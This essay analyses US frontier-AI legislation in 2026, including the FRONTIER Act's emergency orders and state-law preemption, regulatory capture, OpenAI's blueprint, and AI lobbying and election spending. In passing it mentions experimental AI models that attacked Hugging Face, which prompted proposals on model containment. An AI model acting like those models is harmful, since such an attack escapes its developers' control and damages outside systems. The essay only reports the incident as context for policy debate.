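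The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs there were, what kept new ones out of the market, and how independent they were of the AI industry. This is the best review provision in the three proposals because the reviewer has no role in running the system. The office would notice if nobody had a license. But its report would not cover the Under Secretary's other decisions, such as raising a threshold to benefit one company.

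### How would emergency orders work?

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Because the power includes internal use, it would cover experimental models like those that attacked Hugging Face.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold one and decide. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. To continue the restriction, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. The final order would lapse after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times,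 but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time.

The limits on provisional orders meet several of the conditions that Buchanan's reasoning suggests. Each order would have to name the model, describe the danger and state what would end the restriction. Congress would get a copy within three days. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order when the first lapsed unless the facts were materially different. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to prove the case and let the developer see the information behind the order.

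In the June 2026 dispute, the procedure would have forced the Commerce Department to tell Anthropic its concerns and what would resolve them. But court review would have come too late, because the restriction lasted 18 days and the bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. A developer earning $10 million a day from a model could lose $450 million in 45 days before a judge considered the evidence. The hearing would come sooner, but the Secretary could choose the hearing officer.

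Other gaps would let a Secretary use the power selectively:

- The bill doesn't require similar treatment of similar models. In June, the Secretary could still have restricted Anthropic and left OpenAI alone. A court might call that arbitrary, but only after a final order.
- The Secretary must publish final orders and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders. If a provisional order simply lapsed, the public might never hear of it.
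- A technical assessment is required only if the Secretary has already published methods for making one. A Secretary who published no methods would have more freedom.
- The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other order given for that reason. This provision seems aimed at directives like the one in June, which relied on export controls. But the limit depends on the government's reason for acting. An official could cite another concern, such as foreign espionage, or decline to give a reason, as Commerce did in public. The developer would then have to prove the real reason.

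### The November revisions and the Senate

On November 19, 2026, Trahan announced revisions to the FRONTIER Act. The government would assign evaluators to developers, officials could issue corrective orders, and the Senate would have to confirm the head of the new office.

Assigning evaluators to developers would do the most to limit capture, because a developer could no longer drop an evaluator for a harsh report. But if an official picks the evaluator, the developer has an incentive to lobby the official. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would remove that incentive.

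Corrective orders would fill a gap in the bill. As introduced in July, it required a developer to describe how it would respond to an IVO's recommendations, but not to carry them out. The government's main direct remedy was an emergency order, which the Secretary could use only against an imminent catastrophe. Fixing a specific fault would cost a developer far less than suspending a model, so an official would have less to gain by withholding a corrective order and less reason to fear using one.

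Senate confirmation would add a public hearing where senators could ask the nominee about ties to AI companies. S. 5616 also required confirmation. Confirmation would offer less protection after the appointment, since the president could still dismiss the person at will. The Secretary of Commerce already needs Senate confirmation, and that did not prevent the June directive.

Another federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is still at the outline stage, and senators have been discussing a power to block releases. Under S. 5616, the office could have stopped a release after finding that a developer had not sufficiently reduced a listed risk, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires an imminent catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act's test may be too strict to stop dangerous models, because a developer may already have published the weights by the time a catastrophe is imminent. S. 5616 would have given officials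 wide discretion, since almost any powerful model could fail its test.

The House bill had made limited progress by the autumn. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, was pushing for a committee to amend and vote on it in September. Prompted by the Hugging Face attack, he also wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On September 16, Trahan and Don Beyer, another Virginia Democrat, led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act on AI immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). The next day, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

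Any bill that this Congress hasn't passed when it ends on January 3, 2027 will die. If the FRONTIER Act is among them, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which would give opponents and supporters alike another chance to change it.

### Is one regulator easier to capture than several?

Preemption determines how many governments a company has to influence. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. Its targets include SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. Ripon Advance reports that the sponsors want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules.

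The effect on capture depends on which kind of capture people fear. Suppose four governments regulate frontier AI, one federal and three state, and each has a 20 percent chance of serving the industry instead of the public. If the industry wants weak enforcement, it has to win over all four, because any one of them can still act against a dangerous developer. If the four are independent of one another, the chance of that is

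0.2^4 = 0.16 percent

With a single federal regulator, the chance is 20 percent. But if incumbents want a burdensome rule that keeps out rivals, they need only one government to adopt it, since most AI companies sell in every large state. The chance that at least one of four does so is

1 − 0.8^4 = 59 percent

People who expect capture to weaken the rules, as most of Wei's interviewees did, have a reason to want several regulators. R Street expects capture to produce rules that hurt small companies, which is a reason to want one regulator or none.

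The four governments are not really independent, which weakens both conclusions. New York replaced much of its own law with California's text, so a company that influenced California's wording also influenced New York's. Copying also keeps compliance costs down, because a framework written for SB 53 should satisfy most of the RAISE Act. For now, the main extra cost comes from differences such as New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Costs would rise if a dozen states each required their own audits. Large developers could afford those audits more easily than smaller ones, but the current laws exempt smaller companies from most of the heavier duties.

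States can also learn from one another's mistakes. If Illinois requires audits and California doesn't, legislators elsewhere can compare the results before they decide. A national rule prevents that comparison, and a mistake in it affects everyone until Congress corrects it.

The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, would preempt fewer state laws than the June draft. For three years, the draft would have displaced every state law that specifically regulated the development of AI models, while the Act would displace state laws only on subjects that it regulates itself. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at AVERI, welcomed the "narrower preemption" in a statement on Capitol Releases. California could still sue OpenAI under its public nuisance law, because the bill preserves laws that don't target AI developers. The bill would preempt a state licensing system, but a state ban on unreasonably risky releases,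 like the one New York briefly had, might survive because it doesn't concern disclosure, audits or incident reports.

State attorneys general could also receive developers' reports and sue under the federal act, so several enforcers would apply a single set of rules. This is probably the best compromise available, but the bill lets the US Attorney General block state cases. Once the federal government sues a company over a violation, states can't sue it for the same violation, and any case they have already begun must stop. If the federal case ends in a lenient settlement that counts as a binding decision, the state case may never resume. The Justice Department could therefore protect a company from state enforcement by suing it and settling on lenient terms.

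Preemption would also begin before some of the federal duties that replace state law. The bill does not delay preemption, but it gives large developers a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks. During that year, neither California nor the federal government would require one. The yearly compliance audits would not have to begin until then either, and Illinois could not enforce its own audit requirement in the meantime. The requirement for an outside assessment of whether a developer's safeguards are good enough could take effect much later, because it begins only after the Under Secretary has licensed an IVO. Until then, no state could require a similar assessment.

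The ban on state laws also makes federal favors more valuable. If the Under Secretary raised a threshold so that a developer no longer needed an IVO, no state could require the developer to hire one. Without preemption, the company would have to win the same exemption from each state.

Congress could fix most of this by making preemption depend on whether federal audits are working. States would lose authority over audits only once licensed IVOs were assessing the largest developers, and would regain it if Congress repealed the federal duties, a court struck them down, or the Under Secretary exempted a company. Developers that want one national rule would then have a reason to help make it work.

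## Can companies capture the drafting of the safeguards?

Legislatures have to pass every safeguard described so far, and AI companies lobby legislatures as well as agencies. A critic can therefore accept the case for sunset clauses, narrow mandates and outside audits and still expect the wrong versions to become law. A company that can't persuade an official to overlook a rule can try to persuade legislators to write it so that it never applies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) also counts this as capture, because its definition includes legislatures.

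Each safeguard can be written to suit the companies it binds. A sunset clause can end developers' duties while the ban on state laws continues. A revenue threshold can be set just high enough to exempt a particular company, and an audit rule can let the developer pick its auditor. Favors written into a statute would also last longer than those granted by an agency, since a court can strike down a regulation that departs from the statute but can't strike down a statute merely because it favors someone.

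The objection applies equally to the law many critics want, which would block state AI rules and put nothing in their place. That law would come from the same legislators, after lobbying by some of the same companies.

### Agreeing on rules before the cards are dealt

Buchanan and Tullock answered this problem by arguing that people choosing a rule for many future decisions can't tell which side of each decision they will be on, so they have a selfish reason to choose a fair rule. Poker players will readily agree before the deal that a flush beats a straight, but a player holding a straight would be less willing to agree afterwards. Brennan and Buchanan called this the veil of uncertainty. The philosopher John Rawls had asked people to imagine not knowing their place in society, whereas Buchanan relied on doubts that people really have. Those doubts grow when a rule is general and will last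 a long time.

AI companies already know how some rules would affect them. Anthropic knows that its revenue will not fall below $500 million before the next law takes effect. A developer that publishes its models' weights knows that a duty to recall dangerous models would hurt it. But no company can be sure who will lead the field in three years, or whose model will cause the next serious incident. The veil of ignorance should therefore work better for rules on reporting incidents than for revenue thresholds, where every company knows which side it is on.

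Delay can thicken the veil. Suppose a clause is worth $100 million a year to whichever company leads the field and costs each of the others the same amount. Today's leader has an 80 percent chance of keeping its lead each year, and a company that loses the lead never regains it. If the clause takes effect after *t* years, the leader's expected gain in its first year is

$100 million × (2 × 0.8^t − 1)

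The leader expects to gain $100 million from its own clause if the clause takes effect at once, $60 million if it takes effect after one year and $2.4 million if it takes effect after three. If the delay is four years, the leader expects to lose money.

This conflicts with the case for short sunset clauses. A three-year law that starts immediately covers only the years companies can forecast, so they will bargain over it knowing roughly how its wording will affect them. A longer-lasting law makes them consider positions they might hold later, but it also keeps any mistakes in force for longer. A legislature could delay the clauses that affect companies differently, such as thresholds, and let them expire some years after they take effect. Delaying incident reporting would be hard to justify, because the reports are most useful now.

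### OpenAI's blueprint and the bills

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In the same week, Sam Altman met congressional leaders, and Obernolte and Trahan released their draft of the Great American AI Act. Khan (2026), in a commentary with the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, asks what it would take to make each provision of OpenAI's plan work.

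| Provision | OpenAI's blueprint | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | "Large" developers and the "most capable" models, without numbers | Revenue above $500 million | Tests of computing power, revenue and spending |
| Outside audits | Yearly, plus periodic assessments by certified bodies | Twice a year | Yearly, plus assessments every six months for the largest developers |
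| Government's role before release | CAISI must evaluate the model but can't block it | No approval | No approval, but large developers must file first |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | Emergency orders |
| Incident reports | Incidents involving deployed models | Reports to CAISI | Loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees | Protection for employees and contractors | No section |
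| State laws | Blocked on "the same frontier safety risks" | Blocked for three years | Blocked permanently, on fewer subjects |
| Expiry | None | Three years for the main parts | None, except for emergency orders |

The July bill is tougher on incidents than OpenAI's blueprint but omits the compulsory evaluation that OpenAI wanted. The November revisions move the bill further from the blueprint.

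A single adjective can narrow the duty to report incidents. OpenAI's plan covers incidents involving "deployed models", so a law with that wording might not have required a report on the Hugging Face attack, which involved experimental models. OpenAI is very unlikely to have foreseen the attack when it chose the word, and it later asked California for broader coverage. But even without foreseeing an incident, a company may prefer a reporting duty that excludes models it hasn't deployed.

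Khan's most serious objection concerns the evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but it could release the model anyway. It could also release the model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment. If CAISI could finish eight evaluations in the time allowed, two models would go unevaluated when developers submitted ten, and twelve when they submitted twenty. A company that disliked the evaluations could therefore avoid them through a small cut in CAISI's budget, without any change to the law. Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a temporary extension when CAISI is late.

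The blueprint also leaves the most important measurements for later. CAISI would work with developers on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI, and would use figures they supplied. Khan thinks this influence could outlast any favorable wording in the statute, because whoever writes the benchmark largely decides which models count as dangerous. Legislators could vote for a neutral law and never see the part that companies shaped. Khan would keep industry's expertise but have CAISI publish its methods, get outsiders to validate them and retain the final say.

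Some of OpenAI's requests would help established companies more directly. It wants legal certainty for developers to share safety information, which Khan interprets as a request for protection from antitrust law. Rivals could use that protection to exchange news of a cyberattack, which is fairly harmless, but also to agree on when to release models. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier models that have not passed a recognized evaluation. That is sensible for government security, but it could leave agencies buying from a short list of incumbents. OpenAI wrote that the law should not lock in today's industry structure, but it gave no threshold and did not settle who would pay for compliance, so Khan could not tell whether the plan would protect startups.

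OpenAI has been open about its strategy. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, asked states to pass laws that mirror one another until Congress acts, and warned that extra provisions would cause "policy creep". The company also called many provisions of the Obernolte-Trahan draft worthy of support. Uniform state laws would save everyone money, but they would also mean that a company had to win each argument over their provisions only once.

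### Does agreement prove capture?

A company and the public can want the same rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for the point that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not prove capture. Under the definition of capture Wei and colleagues use, a critic must also show that the company's influence produced the rule and that the rule harms the public.

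Suppose one clause in five in AI bills is a harmful favor to a company. The company would publicly support 90 percent of those favors. It would also support 60 percent of the other clauses, because it can live with them or sees their value. If the company supports a particular clause, the chance that the clause is a favor is

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 27 percent

which is only a little above the 20 percent that a critic would have guessed without knowing the company's view. Now suppose somebody finds the clause, word for word, in a private memo from the company to the bill's sponsor, and that this happens with half of all favors but only 5 percent of other clauses. On that evidence alone, the chance rises to 71 percent. The numbers are invented, but they explain why evidence about how a clause got into a bill is worth much more than evidence about who likes it.

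Useful evidence would include earlier drafts, meeting dates, signs that the sponsor had intended something else, and whether the company asked for the change against the advice of people with nothing to gain.

AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in earlier literature and media reports, then found 249 cases that fit them in 100 articles about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. This is good evidence that companies try to influence AI policy in many ways, but it can't show how often they succeeded. The sample also consisted of articles about contested negotiations, where one would expect to find such cases.

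The history of SB 1047 comes closer. In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if Senator Wiener amended it. Its requests included removing a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and limiting penalties imposed before any harm had occurred. The August amendments removed the division and reserved civil penalties for cases of harm or imminent danger, although the Board of Frontier Models survived. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued for federal rules instead. Anthropic's influence is clear, but the harm to the public is disputed. Removing the division gave officials less discretion, while the change to penalties made developers less likely to be penalized for risks that happened to turn out well.

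It is harder to trace who got the audits removed from SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The committee analysis of SB 53 doesn't identify the opponents who applied the pressure, and Governor Hochul's public demands don't reveal which companies, if any, persuaded her to prefer California's wording. Removing the audits is probably the most likely example of capture in these three bills, because it freed developers from a check. But a legislator could have dropped them in good faith, on the grounds that hardly any qualified auditors existed.

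### What AI companies spend on lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Older technology companies still spend more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

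| Company | Federal lobbying, first half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $6.5 million | Similar to earlier years |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | Similar to earlier years |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |

The figures in the table come from the *Financial Times*, as reported in Norwegian by Digi.no in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. They cover all the companies' lobbying, including on data centers, so only part of the money concerned safety rules. The sums are also tiny for these companies. At its August 2026 rate, Anthropic earned $3.53 million in about half an hour, so the cost of lobbyists is unlikely to limit what it asks for.

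The totals also don't show what a company wanted. Anthropic outspent OpenAI while asking for a government power to block models, which OpenAI's blueprint rejected. Some of the money now supports regulation, most clearly in the 2026 elections. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but that is no longer true.

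### Election money on both sides

Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Those focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also large donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

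*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. Such a condition has limited effect if the gift frees other donors' money for campaigns.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran in a June congressional primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on federal lobbying in the third quarter. Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the combined figure slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither network clearly got the result it paid for.

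AI political spending also did badly in the general election. Leading the Future's two affiliated super PACs spent $4.8 million on a losing Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that crypto and AI groups together spent $250 million, and that they spent most of their money in competitive races on candidates who lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

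The money may have had influence even where it failed to win elections. A state legislator who has watched a group spend $8 million against the author of one AI bill may soften the next bill without being lobbied. White similarly attributes the influence of crypto super PACs largely to lawmakers' fear, and thinks the losses have reduced it. If so, AI companies may find legislators harder to frighten in 2027 than in 2025.

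Voters can't easily tell who is paying, though. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog group alleges this broke disclosure rules. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts total giving by AI developers and a few key individuals at more than $180 million before the midterms. That total counts donations rather than spending and includes groups that don't name their donors.

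Public choice theory applies to the safety side as well. Anthropic could comply fairly cheaply with rules modeled on its own practices. Evaluators would gain clients from compulsory audits, and policy groups would gain influence from a larger AI agency. Some advocates also work close to the drafting. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which has received money from the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, funds technology fellows who work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Those fellows may well improve bills that few legislators could write alone, but critics can fairly ask the same questions about them as about industry lobbyists.

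The same standard of proof should protect them. Even the R Street Institute cites a Pew poll in which 57 percent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and only 25 percent rated its benefits as high. A legislator who votes for a safety bill may simply be following public opinion.

### Can open drafting help?

*Law Proofing the Future* cites Thomas Metcalf's article *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) for three features that make AI especially prone to capture: rapid innovation, companies' better information, and the concentration of resources in a few companies. These features also make the usual remedies less reliable. Outsiders can comment on a bill but may not know which tests are feasible, a cost estimate can be out of date within a year, and few public-interest groups can afford to follow every amendment.

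Published comments are the easiest remedy to study because federal agencies already have to invite them. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The researchers found little sign that comments alone let industry dominate what officials learn, but they did not measure what officials did with the comments. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

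Congress has no general duty to collect or answer comments on a bill, but Obernolte and Trahan released their draft early and asked for feedback. The industry group NetChoice objected that the bill's audits could expose trade secrets, while two union leaders called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). By July the sponsors had narrowed both the ban on state laws and the group of developers that needed a licensed evaluator, so each side could claim a partial victory. If they had published every submission and briefly explained each change, outsiders could have judged which objections persuaded the sponsors and whether the reasons were good.

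Delaying a clause's effective date would give companies less reason to tilt it in their favor, as the earlier calculation suggests, but only if the delay is long enough that they can't predict their positions when it takes effect. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day delay before a new threshold applies is too short for that. But a long delay gives opponents time to rewrite the law, as happened with the high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act, and companies may have more money and influence by the time legislators revisit it.

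An outside cost estimate could expose a rule that looks neutral but favors large companies. The Congressional Budget Office already estimates what many bills would cost the government and private businesses. For AI bills, it could add a breakdown by company size. A fixed cost of $5 million a year is 1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but less than 0.01 percent for one that earns $65 billion. The estimate would also have to cover the expected harm from weaker rules, or every exemption would look like a saving. Much of the data would come from developers, so the office would need to publish its assumptions.

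Disclosing who proposed which text would address capture most directly. Federal lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on and how much it spent, but not the changes it wanted. Legislators could publish the written amendments they receive alongside each new version of a bill, naming the sender and any client or major funder behind the sender. Lobbyists could avoid this by making requests in person or through a trade association, and knowing that OpenAI wrote an amendment would not settle whether it was a good one. Disclosure would still help critics respond early. Because OpenAI published the text of its blueprint, Khan could criticize it line by line within about two weeks, while Congress still had time to choose different wording.
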